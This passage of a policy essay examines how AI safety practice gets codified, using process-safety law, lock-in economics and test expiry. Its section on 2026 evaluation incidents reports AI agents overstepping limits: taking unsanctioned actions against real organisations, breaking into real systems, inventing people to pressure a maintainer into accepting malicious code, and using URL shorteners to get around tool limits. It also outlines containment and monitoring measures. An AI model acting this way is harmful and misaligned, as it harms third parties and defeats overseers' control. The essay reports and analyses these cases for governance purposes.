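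A dispute at a BP refinery in Ohio shows the trouble this vagueness can cause. A relief valve may not work properly if too much pressure is lost in the pipe leading to it. OSHA relied on a 3 per cent limit from published industry guidance, while BP had an internal limit of 5 to 7 per cent, according to the Louisiana Law Blog. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) had to decide whether OSHA had proved that the practice it named was binding on BP. OSHRC's *Commission Issues Decision in BP Products North America, Inc* dates the citations to March 2010. The Commission did not rule until 2018, when it sharply cut the charges and penalties, as EHS Today's *Petroleum Refineries* (2018) reports.

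In the meantime, OSHA tried to clarify the phrase in a 2015 memo. The engineering consultancy Kenexis noted that OSHA's interpretation could cover documents that no consensus body had approved, and that some companies thought the agency was rewriting the rule without the proper procedure. OSHA replaced the memo a year later, saying that its policy had not changed. In the new memo, OSHA (2016) treats "shall" as the drafters' view that a practice is a mandatory minimum for controlling a hazard. If an AI law used similar words, a committee that chose "shall" for a voluntary guideline could be setting a minimum that inspectors would later enforce.

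California's SB 53 is less closely tied to outside practice. A large developer must publish a framework and explain in it how it incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. A developer could probably satisfy that clause while adopting very little. But the section quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also requires the developer to comply with its own framework, so a voluntary practice becomes binding once the company includes it. This gives companies a reason to make few commitments or keep them vague.

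The EU Code of Practice expects companies to meet the "state of the art", which it describes as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. This standard rises as the science improves, but a company can't look it up and may disagree with the regulator about what it is. The Code's requirement that companies define measurable tiers of risk is easier to apply. They must include at least one tier that their model has not reached, so a company whose model reaches the top tier has to write a new one.

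Some American states have passed laws that give legal protection to firms that follow a named framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, can protect a company that finds its own violation through internal review if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. The Texas legislature had no regular session in 2026, so the defence presumably still stands. Colorado's 2024 AI Act contained a defence for firms that followed NIST's framework or the ISO/IEC 42001 standard. Legislators postponed the Act to June 2026 before anyone could use the defence, and efforts to replace the Act followed, so a company would need to check the current law before relying on the defence.

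| Law or code | What it refers to | How the duty stays current | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US process safety rule | Good engineering practice in general | It follows changes in practice | Companies and inspectors can disagree for years about what it requires |
| SB 53 | Standards and consensus practices, as the company chooses to use them | The company reviews its framework every year | The company can choose little |
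| EU Code of Practice | The state of the art | It follows research | Nobody can look the duty up |
| Texas defence | NIST's latest profile, or another recognised framework | New versions apply automatically | A company can pick the easiest framework |

### Courts, tools and the habit of stopping at the minimum

A practice can become fixed without legislation. In American negligence law, an industry's usual practice is evidence of reasonable care, though not conclusive. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

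Courts can, in principle, penalise an industry for keeping a weak practice, but a company's lawyer will still usually prefer the published guideline. If something goes wrong, a company that followed the guideline is easier to defend than one that used a better but unfamiliar test and has to explain why it departed from the guideline.

Money and tools already invested in a test also make guidance harder to change. Suppose an AI company has used one benchmark for three years. It has software to run the tasks, staff who know the scoring, and a chart of results in every annual report. Switching to a better benchmark would make much of that software and knowledge useless, and the new scores would not be comparable with those in the chart. Auditors and insurers who had built checklists around the old test would have to revise them.

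Companies may also treat a minimum as a target, so a guideline could improve the worst company's practice but give the best one an excuse to stop improving. A commenter on the post by O'Keefe and colleagues argues that standards mainly spread good practice from leading organisations to everyone else, and have trouble influencing the leaders. This is a serious limitation for frontier AI, because the leaders account for most of the risk.

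*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that policymakers often treat AI evaluations as if they were consensus standards, even though companies that sell AI help design and promote the evaluations. A popular benchmark can therefore become the accepted measure of safety before any committee has approved it, without the objections, replies and appeals that a standards body would require.

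### Arthur and David on lock-in

In a 1989 model by the economist Brian Arthur, people chose in turn between two technologies, each of which became more valuable as more people used it. An early lead could become permanent, and the same reasoning applies to safety tests.

Suppose half of all companies prefer test A and half prefer test B, and the preferred test is worth 10 points more to each company. Every existing user adds 2 points to a test's value, because tools improve and results become comparable. A company that prefers B will nevertheless choose A when:

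**2 × (users of A − users of B) > 10**

Once A leads by six users, every later company chooses it, including those that would have preferred B. If companies arrive in random order, one of the tests will gain a lead of six after 36 choices on average, and each test is equally likely to do so. But if the first three companies choose A because of a guideline, A's chance of being the test that gains this lead rises to (3 + 6) ÷ 12, or 75 per cent. The calculation does not depend on which test is better at detecting danger.

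In the model, shared data formats might delay lock-in by letting companies compare results across tests. Each extra user might then add only 1 point, so lock-in would require a lead of 11, which would take 121 choices on average. There are far fewer frontier developers than that, so both tests might survive long enough for people to find out which is better.

The QWERTY keyboard, as Paul David described it in 1985, is the best-known example of lock-in. Typists learned the layout most offices had, and offices kept buying it because most typists knew it. David identified three conditions for lock-in: skills and machines have to match, costs fall as use spreads, and investments are hard to reverse. All three exist to some degree in AI testing.

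But QWERTY may not be an example of a bad practice surviving. In 1990 Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis examined the evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was better and found it weak, partly because August Dvorak was involved in some of the favourable tests. If the two layouts are about equally good, the world lost little by keeping QWERTY.

### Whether early standards keep weak practice alive

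Before blaming a standard for a weak practice, we would want evidence that a better practice was available and affordable, and that organisations outside the standard's reach adopted it sooner. Few histories include that comparison.

Password rules come fairly close to being an example of weak guidance that became fixed. In the early 2000s NIST published advice that encouraged organisations to require awkward mixtures of characters and regular password changes. Its main author, Bill Burr, had little data on real passwords and later said he regretted much of it. NIST reversed the advice in 2017 because such rules lead people to choose predictable passwords. The better practice was well known by then and cost almost nothing, yet the payment card industry's 2022 security standard still called for a change every 90 days in some cases where a password was the only check. Contracts and audits evidently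 helped to keep the old rule in use. NIST was only partly to blame, though, since organisations had been making people change passwords long before its advice.

Other cases are harder to interpret. The Nelson curve for carbon steel stayed in API's practice for decades, but refiners also saved money by not buying better steel, and inspectors rarely found the damage that would have discredited the curve. Boilermakers lowered their safety factors repeatedly while a formal code was in force, so a standard doesn't always prevent change.

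There is therefore fairly good evidence that a published practice can outlast its justification. The evidence that publishing early caused the harm is weak, because cost, habit and ignorance were usually present too and people tend to study the standards that went wrong. A committee has good reason to make its guidance easy to change, but less reason to avoid writing any.

### When the standards come late

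Delaying rules also delays the protection they give people. The EU's AI Act was due to impose duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026, and on a second group from August 2027. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). People affected by the first group of systems must therefore wait sixteen months longer.

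Missing standards were a large part of the reason for the delay. CEN and CENELEC had missed their original 2025 deadline, and the European Commission's first proposal for the delay, in November 2025, tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other compliance support. But the Commission also cited slow progress in setting up national authorities, and it was running a wider campaign to cut regulatory burdens. Companies and some governments had lobbied for a pause. The final law uses fixed dates, so the duties will begin even if the standards are unfinished. Late standards were the best argument for delay, but nobody can say whether it would have happened without them.

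### How unwritten habits harden

If no standard exists, companies still need some way to decide what is normal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing industry practice then becomes the baseline. "Normalisation of deviance" means that people come to accept a departure from safe practice because it has not yet caused a disaster.

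The term comes from studies of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. Eventually, engineers who wanted to postpone the launch had to show that it was unsafe, when their managers should have had to show that it was safe.

Barkett and colleagues identify four causes, all of which they also see in AI companies:

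- pressure to deliver
- treating past success as proof of safety
- divisions within an organisation that keep warnings from the people who decide
- regulators who grow too close to the companies they oversee

The paper's three case studies are all famous disasters, chosen because investigators documented them thoroughly, and the paper acknowledges that they can't show how often such drift ends in failure. Much of its section on AI is analogy. But its central point is a good reason to doubt that declining to write guidance keeps options open. An unwritten practice can be harder to correct than a written one because it has no author, date or list of assumptions to challenge.

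The argument also counts against relying on guidance alone. People at NASA and Boeing followed approved procedures while the danger grew, so adding another procedure may change little. Barkett and colleagues would give staff who raise safety objections the right to a written reply and let them take the objection to someone outside the management chain that is under pressure to deliver.

### The 2026 evaluation incidents

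Evaluators of AI agents had an unwritten habit of this kind. They often gave a model open internet access and switched off the filters that block cyberattacks, to see what it could do for a real attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the UK institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

In late July the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases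 only human vigilance had prevented it.

Anthropic had separately found that its models had broken into real systems during tests built by an outside partner. A configuration error had connected the models to the internet, although they had been told in their instructions that they had no access.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 July | The UK institute notices unusual traffic and stops the test within about an hour |
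| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents from its partner's tests |
| 4 August | The UK institute publishes its incident report |
| 31 August | Anthropic publishes practices that it has asked outside testers to adopt |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident, which dates from January |
| 1 October | The UK institute reports that it has made its promised changes and can resume most testing |
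| 9 October | Anthropic discloses less serious unintended actions, some on US government websites |

The practices in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) apply to anyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Testers should block internet access by default and check the block before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a workaround. A monitor should watch each run and end it if the agent leaves its permitted scope.

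Testers should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", a detail that would have been hard to foresee. When the second statement was false, a model that reached a real website had some reason to think the site was part of the simulation. But wording alone won't solve the problem. According to Shepparton News, OpenAI said its agent's two unapproved actions in the British tests had used the internet in ways the prompt forbade.

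These corrections were very fast for engineering guidance. Anthropic published its practices 32 days after its first disclosure, and the AI Security Institute resumed most of its testing 65 days after the alert. Both organisations could change their own rules without a ballot, and the evidence was too plain to dispute. The institute had also said publicly which changes it would make before resuming its riskiest tests.

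Detection was much slower. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January break-in, which staff found about seven months later, in August, while assembling material for an outside review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of roughly 481 million transcripts. Automated checks flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review by an AI model, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

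Researchers also disagree about what needed correcting. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that an AI system asked to hack will hack, and that talk of agents "going rogue" obscures the human decisions involved. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, thinks the repeated choice of unauthorised routes is a serious problem in the models themselves. The new practices mostly address Mitchell's concern. They would contain an agent that behaves badly but would not make it behave better, a task Anthropic treats as continuing research.

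Some of the lesson has begun to reach wider guidance, such as *Securing AI testing environments*, a publication from the Australian government's cyber agency. Such guidance may need to cover more than tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, such as Claude using URL-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. A guideline that covered only cyber evaluations would miss any such cases in a company's everyday use of its own models.

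### How quickly a codified test expires

Tests can go out of date just as fast. On 13 April 2026, the AISI published its cyber evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had taken over its most difficult network in every completed run. That network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Even so, the two reports came less than eight months apart.

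ARC-AGI-3, a test of general reasoning, lasted about as long. Leading models scored below 1 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March 2026. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one, according to results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. If a guideline had specified the test but not the setup, a developer could have reported either score.

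A committee can estimate whether a named test will be any use by the time the guideline appears:

**useful life after publication = time until the test expires − time spent drafting**

If a test stays useful for eight months and the committee chooses it at the start, a one-month process leaves seven months of use. ISO's fastest track takes 18 months, so it would publish the test ten months after it stopped being useful. These two tests became outdated unusually fast, and others will last longer, but a committee can't know in advance which ones.

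| Document | Revision record or schedule |
|---|---|
| CCPS hazard evaluation guidelines | Editions in 1985, 1992 and 2008 |
| IEC 61882, the HAZOP standard | Editions in 2001 and 2016 |
| ISO standards generally | Review about every five years, with 18 to 36 months to write a standard |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft in January 2026, apparently still not final in early December |
| EU Code of Practice | Finished in July 2025, with a review due at least every two years |

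CCPS could wait sixteen years between editions because hazard evaluation was changing slowly. The EU Code's two-year review may be quick enough for its contents, which are mostly processes and general duties, but it would be too slow for a list of cyber tests.

### Remedies and what they cost

An AI committee could put expiry dates on its guidance, such as six months for named tests and three years for record-keeping rules. ANSI's rules already set time limits. A standards developer should revise, reaffirm or withdraw a standard within five years, and the standard lapses after ten if nobody acts. Frequent reviews would mean regular work for the same few experts, who may start renewing clauses without reading them. Requiring one new piece of evidence for each renewal would help. A lapse could also leave companies with no rule, so basic protections such as isolating test agents should stay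 in force until the committee replaces them.

Fixed review dates are a poor guide to when an AI practice will fail, so the committee can name events that trigger a review of a clause, such as a serious incident or a leading model scoring above 90 per cent on a listed test. A useful trigger for the British institute would have been "reconsider internet access before testing each new generation of models". Each review needs a deadline and a named person responsible for it, or it will not happen. Some reviews will prove unnecessary. All twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* provide for updates, but a company can use an update to loosen its rules. A committee should therefore publish its reasons for each update.

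**Versioned references in law.** US federal agencies that incorporate a standard into a regulation must normally name one edition, and later editions don't count until the agency amends the rule. OSHA's regulations still include editions from the 1960s. Referring to the latest version instead, as Texas does, keeps the law current but lets a private committee or an agency change people's legal position without a vote in the legislature. Ohio's 2018 data security law is a reasonable compromise. It protects companies that follow certain frameworks and gives them a year to adopt each new version. This design is sound, though a year is probably too long for AI tests.

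**Equivalence clauses** let a company use a different method if it can show that the method works at least as well. The EU's AI Act has one for the most capable models, requiring a developer that doesn't follow the Code of Practice to demonstrate another adequate way to comply. Equivalence clauses are the most direct protection against lock-in because companies can adopt a better test before the committee has approved it. But somebody has to judge whether the method works as well, and large companies can afford more persuasive paperwork. A committee could require the company to run both tests on the same model and publish the results, which would also give researchers the comparison they need.

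SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reports are the quickest way to learn that a practice has failed, but only if people look for failures, which can take a lot of work. In its second search, Anthropic had to review millions of transcripts to find four incidents. Companies may also fear lawsuits if they report candidly. Barkett and colleagues recommend following the model of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes independently of both the industry and the aviation regulator and publishes its findings in full. An AI version would need legal access to companies' records, which voluntary guidance can't provide.

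A committee should sometimes withdraw a clause before it has a replacement. If a test no longer distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones, companies are better off knowing that they have no valid test than passing a useless one. Withdrawal embarrasses the drafters and wastes money that companies have spent on compliance. Other organisations' rules may also stay the same, as they did when NIST changed its password advice. The committee should therefore keep a list of the laws, contracts, audit schemes and software that cite each clause, and write to the people responsible for them when the clause changes. The list will never be complete, but it is much easier to start while the guideline has few users.
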